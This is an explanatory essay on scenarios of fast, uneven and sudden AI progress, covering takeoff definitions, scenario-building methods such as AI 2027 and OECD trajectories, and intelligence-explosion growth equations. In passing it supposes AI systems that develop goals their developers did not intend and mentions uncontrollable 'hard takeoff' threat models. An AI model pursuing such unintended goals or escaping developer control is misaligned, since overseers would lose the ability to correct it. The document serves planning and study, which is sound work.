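# Scenarios of fast, uneven and sudden AI progress, and the safety priorities each implies

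## What it means for AI progress to be fast, uneven or sudden

AI progress is growth in what artificial intelligence systems can do. Over the past decade, the most advanced systems have gone from laboratory curiosities to tools that have changed software development and cybersecurity. The foreword to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) calls the future course of this change highly uncertain. Governments, AI companies and safety researchers must still choose now among laws, tests and research programmes that take years to prepare. Many plan with scenarios, which are coherent accounts of one way the future could go. Scenarios of AI progress differ mainly in how fast AI improves, whether it improves evenly across tasks, and whether it improves in jumps.

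### Scenarios, forecasts and models

Climate researchers have used scenarios for decades, and their definition also works well for AI. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, describes scenarios as plausible descriptions of the future based on a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces, such as prices and the rate of technological change, and says they are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Someone can therefore write a scenario in which AI does most AI research by 2029 without claiming that this will happen, but they have to work out what else would be true if it did and what would follow. Critics can fault the scenario as incoherent or far-fetched, but they cannot score it for accuracy as they would a weather forecast.

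A forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is, or when it will happen, such as a 30 per cent chance that AI will be doing most AI research by the end of 2029. Once the dates of enough forecasts have passed, anyone can check whether the outcomes rated at 30 per cent happened about 30 per cent of the time.

A quantitative model is a set of equations that turns assumptions into numbers, and it can produce either scenarios or forecasts. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy contains one of the best-known models of AI progress. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model has sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones, each with a range of possible values. A computer draws one value for each parameter, simulates the resulting world, and repeats this many times. A single run is a scenario with numbers attached.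 Readers who trust the ranges can treat all the runs together as a forecast, but the essay describes every number in the model as an educated guess at best.

Planners use scenarios under deep uncertainty, when experts disagree about both the probabilities and how the system in question works, as they do with AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, observes that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. It also cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. That was thirteen years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before, so a plan built around a single such date would need rewriting after every survey.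 The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, and rewording a question can by itself shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

Sarma and colleagues compare the situation to defence planning. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling how probable one is, because it is plausible and serious enough to need a plan. The Government Office for Science similarly intends its five scenarios to help officials test their assumptions and write policy that works in more than one future. The drawback is that scenarios without probabilities don't help planners decide how much money or attention each one deserves relative to the others.

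### Speed, evenness and smoothness

AI progress is fast when capability rises a lot in a short time, uneven when the gains differ across domains such as programming, biology or office work, and sudden when capability jumps above its earlier trend. People often treat these as the same distinction, partly because in the best-known story about advanced AI, a machine suddenly becomes much better at everything.

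An invented example shows how fast, uneven and sudden progress differ. Suppose a test scores AI in programming, biology and office work, and the general score is the average of the three. On each of three possible paths, the general score goes from 10 to 40 in three years.

| Path | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Programming, biology, office work in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and steep | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40, 40, 40 |
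| Flat, then a jump | 10 | 11 | 12 | 40 | 40, 40, 40 |
| One domain far ahead | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100, 10, 10 |

Every path averages ten points a year over the three years. On the jumping path, however, the score rose one point a year for the first two years and 28 points in the third, which is 28 years of progress at the old rate. A developer who tested the system at the end of year 2 would have seen a score of 12 and had a year or less to prepare for a score of 40. The lopsided path has the same average score as the smooth one every year, but its programming score rises from 10 to 100 while the other two domains don't change. If the danger comes from what a very good programmer can do, a developer who tracked only the average would miss it. Speed can also vary independently of smoothness and evenness. If the smooth path took thirty years instead of three, it would gain one point a year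 and still be just as smooth and even.

Smooth progress can still be alarming. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but nobody would want to ski down. Progress can also be smooth by one measure and sudden by another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects sudden change, has pointed out that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, added only a little new technique to earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go performance.

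### Basic measures of capability

Real measures of AI are more complicated than the invented score. *Compute* is the processing power used to build and run AI systems, and researchers usually count it in arithmetic operations. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much compute for training, and its new algorithms get the same result with a third of the compute, effective compute rises thirtyfold.

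Both measure what goes into a system, which is only loosely related to what the system can do. Davidson estimated that training AI that could do all cognitive tasks would take between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as training AI that could do a fifth of them, with the most weight around ten thousand times.

*Time horizon* measures performance directly, as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A system with a four-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may need only minutes itself. The same system will usually reach 80 per cent only on shorter tasks. A horizon measured on software is little evidence of how well a system would do laboratory work. Sarma and colleagues list time horizons among the indicators that governments should track, and suggest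 that planners who assume slow development should revise that assumption once AI can complete software projects of several weeks unaided.

A *capability index* combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Models often reach the ceiling on a leading benchmark within two years of its release, so researchers need an index to compare a new model with an old one that took different tests. The drawback, given in the last row of the table above, is that two systems can have the same index value but very different strengths.

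### Where the vocabulary came from

The idea of runaway progress goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky later argued for a "hard takeoff", or "foom", in which a single system improves so quickly that the rest of the world can no longer control it. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, expecting many AI projects to advance roughly together, but still thought that the world economy might come to double within months. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) reframed the disagreement as a question about how much further improvement each improvement in intelligence leads to, and conceded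 that placing the rival positions on a single scale combines several dimensions that may be independent.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), which counts a takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

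### What counts as a takeoff

Takeoff is, broadly, the period in which AI goes from noticeably speeding up research to far exceeding human ability. Authors disagree about when it begins and ends, and about what to measure in between. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects more than ten definitions. One of them, by Tobias Baumann, avoids any "human-level" threshold because AI will probably surpass people in some domains well before others. Ajeya Cotra also finds the usual thresholds hard to define. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suggests measuring how many years of progress in physical technologies like batteries, materials or robotics, at the old human pace, the world makes in one calendar year.

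| Author | What to watch | What makes a takeoff slow or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Decades or centuries |
| Christiano | World economic output | A four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling |
| Davidson | Time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do 100% | No cut-off; the answer is a length of time |
| Baumann | Share of economic activity due to autonomous AI | The share rises slowly |
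| Cotra | Progress in physical technology | Years, rather than months or less, from automated science to a transformed world |
| Barnett | AI capability against its past trend | "Continuous": roughly on trend |

The same forecast can give different probabilities of a fast takeoff, depending on how takeoff is defined. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives estimates for two definitions, both assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all cognitive work, arrives by 2100. If takeoff runs from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them, Davidson puts the chance that it takes less than three years at about 50 per cent. If it runs from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks in AI research and development alone, the chance is about 30 per cent. The estimates differ because Davidson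 expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. By the time AI could do 20 per cent of tasks in the economy, it could already do well over 20 per cent of those in AI research, so takeoff starts later under the economy-wide definition.

Statisticians could apply Christiano's test. Even a "slow" takeoff would be rapid by this test, since a four-year doubling of output requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas output growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. However, the test registers AI only through its effect on output. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected regulation and inertia to hold world output near its trend until the world ended abruptly, in which case growth figures would give no warning. Barnett uses "no takeoff" for a case that the two labels don't fit well, in which output never doubles within a year.

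*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, considers whether AI that improves AI will cause an intelligence explosion, and whether capability will jump near the human level for some other reason. It interprets Yudkowsky as expecting both, Christiano as expecting only the explosion, and Hanson as expecting neither. Hanson still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months, which would be extremely fast progress without either.

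### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

"Slow takeoff" has carried three meanings. Bostrom uses it for a takeoff that lasts a long time and Christiano for one that follows a smooth path, while many newcomers think it means one that comes at a late date. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made the newcomers' mistake for a long time and complains about the term in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Christiano expected both a smooth path and a late date, which helped to merge the two meanings. Raemon suspects that a smooth takeoff would, if anything, take less calendar time, because AI at each stage helps to build the next, whereas in a sudden one hardly anybody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

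*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* goes further and claims that if both curves are drawn on one graph, the "slow" one is higher at every point. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes both curves reach superintelligence on the same date, when people who believe in slow takeoff usually put that date later. If the curves reflected those beliefs, the slow one would start to climb shortly before the fast one peaked and would reach the top afterwards. Yudkowsky is right about what people tend to believe, and Cotra also grants that slower takeoffs probably go with later starts. But Raemon's complaint still holds, because a tendency for two things to go together is no reason to give them one name. The title *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* needs all three ideas, and a reader who takes "slow" to mean "late" will find it contradictory.

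### Dropped safety constraints

A safety constraint is any rule, test, delay or design limit that a developer accepts to reduce risk. Scenarios in which developers drop such constraints often appear in the same list as fast, uneven and sudden progress, but they describe a decision by developers rather than the path that capability takes. Developers can make that decision on any of the three paths in the example.

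The decision can then change the path of progress. A company that skips a three-month test before each of four successive models may reach the last of them a year sooner. If it lets AI agents run its software research with little supervision, AI's programming ability may pull further ahead of its other abilities. And if a company holds back several models for safety reasons, then releases the best of them in response to a rival, the outside world will see a sudden jump in capability even if progress inside the company was smooth. Restraint can slow progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* relies on coordination to let developers move more slowly through takeoff, and expects coordination to be easier while only a handful of companies lead the field.

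## How scenarios of AI progress are built

A set of scenarios can expose a plan's weaknesses only under conditions that the scenario writers thought to include. Writers of AI scenarios have used at least four methods: combining many uncertainties and discarding the combinations that make no sense, crossing just two uncertainties, reviewing the evidence with experts, and writing one detailed history. The method largely determines whether the set can include uneven progress or a sudden jump.

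### Combining many uncertainties

In morphological analysis, planners list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible outcomes, and check which combinations could occur together. UK officials used this method for the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which they drafted in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit.

The Government Office for Science describes a process that began with five important but hard-to-predict factors in the future of AI: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The team wrote two plausible but extreme outcomes for each factor in 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. They then checked each outcome against every other and threw out combinations that were implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and experts voted for the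 five they found most diverse and informative.

The team scored each finished scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor. "Unpredictable Advanced AI", for example, scores 5 for capability and access but 1 for safety, because anyone can use its powerful but erratic open-source models. None of the five scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation, so a policy that needs close cooperation between countries would fail in all of them. The team deliberately left out largely benign futures. It also left out any response by the UK government, so that officials could add a policy to each scenario and see what changed.

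The revised set of June 2026 uses the same approach with six factors. The office separated job losses from adoption, since AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. It also grouped the scenarios by how capable AI is in 2030. On the lowest trajectory AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, on the middle one it matches most people at most of them, and on the highest it outperforms experts at virtually all. Only one scenario, "Take-Off", is on the highest trajectory, and in it developers race and put safety second. The other four have these scores:

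| Scenario | Capability | Distribution of AI | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026. The most useful scenarios to compare are pairs with equal capability. AI is as capable in Slow Burn as in Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best, and criminals and states use AI to run cyberattacks that last for weeks. A planner who compares the two can see which harms come from better AI and which come from wider access to it.

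The set is much weaker on uneven progress, because capability gets a single score. Every scenario describes AI as strongest where answers are easy to check, as in software, so officials can't use the set to test how a plan would fare if AI advanced fastest in, say, biology instead. Sudden jumps are also hard to represent, because the scores describe AI in 2030 and leave out most of the progress leading up to it. Slow Burn comes closest, with an outlook to 2040 that warns a slowdown could leave institutions "surprised" by later breakthroughs, but that would happen after the scenario ends.

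### Crossing two uncertainties

A simpler method is to pick two uncertainties, draw them as the axes of a chart, and write one scenario for each corner. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the advance of AI and the development of talent as its axes. Its "Supercharged Progress" scenario combines exponential breakthroughs in AI with a workforce that is widely ready to use it.

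Four scenarios are easy to remember and can be discussed in an afternoon. But everything else that matters, such as a trade war or a wave of cyberattacks, has to follow from the two axes, stay the same in all four scenarios, or be added arbitrarily. An axis from slow to fast AI progress also can't represent progress that is fast in programming and slow in biology, or that stalls for three years and then jumps. Planners could make unevenness or suddenness one of the two axes, but they would have to drop another variable.

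The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built the scenarios in *The future of AI* by morphological analysis. To help readers find their way around the set, it also arranges the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and by whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced AI. Crossing these two variables would give only four outcomes, but the set has ten, because each of its five core scenarios has two endings. The Centre also says that the two axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position on them is approximate.

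The Centre for Future Generations describes in unusual detail how it chose the factors for its scenarios. Its staff listed 25 factors and kept nine that could change important decisions and were not mainly causes or effects of the others. They gave each of the nine a checkable yes-or-no definition. For instance, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents could make the whole AI research and development process at least three times faster, and a "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors.

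Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Staff looked for pairs and triplets of outcomes that didn't fit together, rather than assessing every combination. They thought, for example, that the United States and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could automate AI research. Ruling out a race without that ability removes 128 combinations, because the other seven factors can take any values (2⁷ = 128). Staff sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups and wrote a year-by-year story for each. They then revised some of the stories in response to criticism from a panel of 20 experts. The drafts had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, and the final version adds an ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff.

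Staff discarded some futures for reasons other than plausibility. They left out the case in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They say they did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. That is sensible for a planning exercise, but it means that the number of scenarios in which open models cause harm is not evidence of how likely that harm is.

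The Centre also considered a "discontinuous take-off", in which a leading developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this out of the nine core factors, reasoning that such a jump mostly raises the chance of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. This reasoning is doubtful, because the jump would also leave governments almost no time to act, whatever the AI's goals, and that directly affects the decisions the scenarios are meant to inform.

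One of the stories, the Plateau scenario, still includes a smaller jump. Progress has nearly stopped when a fictional company called FrontierAI trains a model with five times more compute than any public model. In one ending, the model is only slightly better, and AI shares crash. In the other, it can suddenly work reliably for much longer, and a rival matches it four months later.

### Reviewing the evidence with experts

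Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) started from the evidence on AI progress itself when they built the scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They reviewed the research, extrapolated trends, interviewed nine specialists (including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell), and had a larger OECD expert group review the results. In their four scenarios, progress by 2030 has stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated. According to the OECD's web page for the paper, the work contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI capabilities and risks.

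For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against its plausibility and a precedent from another technology. The precedent for stalled progress is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after its golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s, computer chips improved at a steady exponential rate for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially. Technologies have therefore followed all four paths, but the precedents don't show which one AI will follow.

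The scenarios also have numbers attached. The best AI in the study's data could complete software tasks of 137 minutes about half the time, and this time horizon was doubling every seven months. The four scenarios differ in what happens to the doubling:

| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours |
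| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

Days in the table are 24 hours long. Eight doublings turn 137 minutes into about 585 hours, or more than 14 weeks of work for a person working 40 hours a week.

On the accelerating path, the first doubling of the horizon takes seven months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before. The total time for any number of doublings therefore never exceeds 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, and the horizon would become infinite in under six years. Hobbs and colleagues stop the curve at a horizon of one month because they expect the measure to break down beyond that point. They call the 10 per cent reduction in each doubling time "relatively arbitrary". Changing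 it to 30 per cent would bring the scenario forward to 2027, and 3 per cent would push it back to 2034.

Trend-based scenarios also go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, the software horizon had reached about 12 hours, according to figures from the evaluation group METR cited by the Government Office for Science. That is three times the stalled scenario's figure for 2030. Progress could still stall, but plans for that now need to start from a higher level.

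This method represents unevenness better than the other sets do. Hobbs and colleagues score nine separate capabilities from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly equal to human performance. The four main scenarios assume that the capabilities keep improving at about their current relative rates. Eight variants depart from the main scenarios, most of them by letting some capabilities pull ahead or fall behind. Here are two of the variants, with scores for five of the nine capabilities:

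| Scenario or variant | Language | Problem solving | Learning and memory | Vision | Physical manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Continues | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Forgetful AI | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Digital-Only AI | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Forgetful AI can do tasks with many steps but tends to fail when it has to remember something that was not in its training data. Employers could give it well-documented work but would struggle to use it in a job that takes months to learn. Even nine scores are coarse, since the one for "problem solving" covers both finding flaws in software and designing a biology experiment.

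None of the four scenarios contains a sudden jump. Breakthroughs appear as one reason why progress might accelerate, but even the accelerating curve is smooth. The study gives no probabilities. The experts interviewed mostly expected performance in line with the slowing and continuing scenarios, but accepted that a much wider range was plausible. Nine interviews are too few to estimate probabilities from, but they suggest that planners shouldn't treat the four scenarios as equally likely.

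### Writing one detailed history

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 as its AI takes over more and more of its research. The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, working out what would come next after each, until it reached an ending. It then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. The group also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about how a crisis might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people.

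*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down. The team wrote the race first because it seemed most plausible to them, then returned to a decision near the end and wrote a more hopeful branch from there. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says they wanted to show what success might look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. While writing the second ending, they tried for a while but could not find a realistic version in which developers could slow down for more than a few months.

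A history written this way shows how one event leads to another. Early in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50 per cent. A rival that stole the model would gain nearly the same advantage, so OpenBrain's executives start to worry much more about security. A table that scores a future as high in capability and low in security can't show that high capability makes poor security more dangerous.

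The format also lets the writer describe uneven progress in as much detail as they like. In *AI 2027*, one of OpenBrain's models knows more facts than any human but is bad at video games it hasn't played before. Its successor is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding which ones are worth running. The writer can also put a jump on any date. Foreign governments in *AI 2027* experience something like a jump when a leak reveals OpenBrain's latest model and they realise they had only seen obsolete ones.

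But a single history is hard to revise. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have taken a lot of rewriting. The group made its detailed forecasts of timelines and takeoff late in the project, so they mostly explained the story's dates and did little to change them. The year in the title, 2027, was the group's single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at publication, but their median dates were somewhat later.

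Writers of a single history also have to decide how many surprises to include. Lifland describes a month in which something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will always leave such events out. But at that rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84 per cent, so a history with none is unlikely. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few. This matters most for scenarios of sudden progress, because a writer who always follows the trend will never include a jump in capabilities.

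### The conjunction objection

A detailed scenario comes true only if many things happen as described. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Even at 90 per cent a step, it is only about 35 per cent. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely as details are added, because details make it easier to imagine. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, so it is almost certain not to happen exactly as written, and some of the readers it persuades may be responding to the storytelling. Lifland says that one attraction of the format was that scenarios feel more pressing and real than abstract arguments.

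The 11 per cent figure is correct only if the steps are independent, and they usually aren't in a story where each event helps to cause the next. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI is good at AI research, in which case each of the ten steps has a 95 per cent chance. If AI is bad at research, each step has only a 20 per cent chance. Each step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now about 48 per cent. Part of the objection still holds, because adding a step can never make a story more likely, and no story is more likely than its least likely step.

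An outcome can also be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If five routes each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to AI that does most AI research, and no two of them could happen together, the total chance of such AI would be 50 per cent. Someone who shows that the details of *AI 2027* are improbable has therefore said little about whether AI will automate research.

The AI Futures Project accepts that many details of its scenario are unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The project defends the detail as a way to show where people disagree, and invites critics to write their own branch from the point where they think the story first goes wrong. For example, a critic might accept that AI will automate coding but deny that it will then automate research. Evidence can help to answer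 that question, whereas calling the whole scenario far-fetched leaves little to discuss. This is a good reason to write in detail, but it doesn't make the story more probable.

### A recipe for a scenario set

The strengths of the four methods can be combined. For example, an official might have to decide by the end of 2027 whether the government needs the power to inspect AI models that companies use internally but have not released.

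1. Start with the decision and its deadline. Leave the decision itself out of the scenarios, as the Government Office for Science does, so that each option can be tried in every one of them.

2. List the uncertainties that could change the answer, and drop those that are mainly causes or effects of others on the list. The official might keep three: how fast AI improves, whether it improves evenly, and whether it jumps.

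3. Define each one so that two people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened. "Fast" could mean that AI makes AI research at least three times faster by 2029. "Uneven" could mean that AI finds software flaws better than experts do but still can't plan a laboratory experiment. A "jump" could be a model at least two years ahead of the previous trend on a named test.

4. Combine the outcomes, which in this case gives eight futures, and discard those that can't happen. Keep a separate list of any that are possible but seem uninteresting, with the reason for leaving them out, so that nobody later mistakes them for impossible ones.

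5. Choose three to five futures that might call for different decisions. If the official would do the same thing in two of them, one can go.

6. Write each as a dated history that starts from current measurements, and include at least one event that is unlikely in any given month. Then ask people outside the team to mark the first step they don't believe and to say what would happen instead. If several of them stop at the same place, write a second branch from there.

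7. Try each option in each future. Inspection may add little if progress is slow and companies release their best models promptly, but it could matter a great deal if internal models are far ahead of public ones.

8. Name early signs for each future: observations that would be likely in that future and unlikely in the others. Each needs a number, a date and somebody responsible for checking it. For fast progress, the official could watch whether the software time horizon starts doubling in less than four months. For uneven progress, a widening gap between test scores in cybersecurity and biology would do. A jump inside a company is harder, because public tests would give no sign of it until the model's release. The official would need results from unreleased models, and finding that there is no way to get them would itself be an argument for the power to inspect.

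## Rapid progress: how AI that does AI research could speed itself up

Good's 1965 argument that machines could design better machines gives no way to tell whether each round of improvement would come faster than the last. Economists and AI forecasters have since put the argument into equations. Most of them study a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without the developer adding chips or human researchers. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and James Tillman say they expect such an explosion to be faster and harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories.

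### The feedback loop

The argument has three premises: AI does AI research, the research improves AI, and the improvements outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

AI already does some AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. It adds that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and that this may never happen.

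Some of this research has already improved AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent whose algorithms cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. A gain that small would not set off an intelligence explosion by itself.

Most of the disagreement is about whether AI's ability to do research would grow faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If a new model can do twice as much research as the old one, but the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much work, progress slows down even if AI does all the work.

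### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a company gets from a fixed set of chips, and let R be research effort. A standard equation from the economics of growth links them:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 19 per cent for the same effort.

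While people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, better software lets companies run more AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

For example, suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3. When A doubles, the extra research effort multiplies the growth rate by 1.74, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.81. Together they raise the growth rate by 41 per cent, so the next doubling takes 71 per cent as long. The table shows what happens for three values of λ−β if the first doubling takes six months.

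| λ−β | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |
| 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 6.0, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4 | 10 years |

In the top row, even an endless series of doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months, in total. A would then be infinite, which is impossible, so some limit must slow progress before that point. In the bottom row, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. Progress continues, but the feedback loop is too weak to maintain the pace of doubling.

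This form of the equation applies only once AI supplies nearly all the research effort. If AI supplies a tenth of it, doubling A raises total effort by only 10 per cent. A feedback loop that will eventually produce explosive growth can therefore have little effect for years.

### Estimating the threshold

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but past growth gives their ratio. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ ÷ β therefore equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers call this ratio *r*, and an explosion requires it to exceed 1.

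Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold. Tadepalli compares this with several earlier estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
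|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so past data can't settle whether the loop would explode.

Some algorithms also help much more in large training runs than in small ones, which complicates the estimates. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. In an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, developers could not keep scaling up their training runs, so part of the past gain would not recur.

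Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small, because AI companies probably measure progress in algorithms every few months, and training compute doesn't grow much in that time. In Davidson's hypothetical example, the gap is longer, and a company trains its 2026 model with three times the compute of its 2025 model. The new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient when measured in the usual way, but only 2.5 times at the 2025 scale.

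With a one-year gap, the correction would lower r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would then fall below the threshold, but one of 1.89 would stay well above it. The correction should be smaller if companies measure every few months. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements needed to replace the invented numbers.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's earlier takeoff model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, has the same feedback loop, but the loop starts long before AI can do all research. The model builds on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much compute it would take to train human-level AI and when developers would have that much. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve at a steady rate. In Davidson's model, progress in both algorithms and chips instead depends on research effort, and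 AI supplies part of that effort.

In rough outline, a simulation starts with companies spending more on research and training runs, which raises effective compute. AI can then do a larger share of tasks, including tasks in AI research, so research speeds up and effective compute rises faster. Davidson guessed that when AI could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in the economy, it would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. In the simulations, automation cut the time from that point to full automation by a factor of about 2.5.

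The length of takeoff depends on how quickly developers cross the gap in effective compute between those two points. Davidson put this gap at about 10,000-fold. Effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years at a steady fivefold a year and two years at a hundredfold.

Davidson gave reasons why the gap could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, so a modest increase in scale might greatly increase ability. It could be larger because AI has advantages such as perfect recall and vast training data, which might let it do a fifth of tasks long before it could do the rest.

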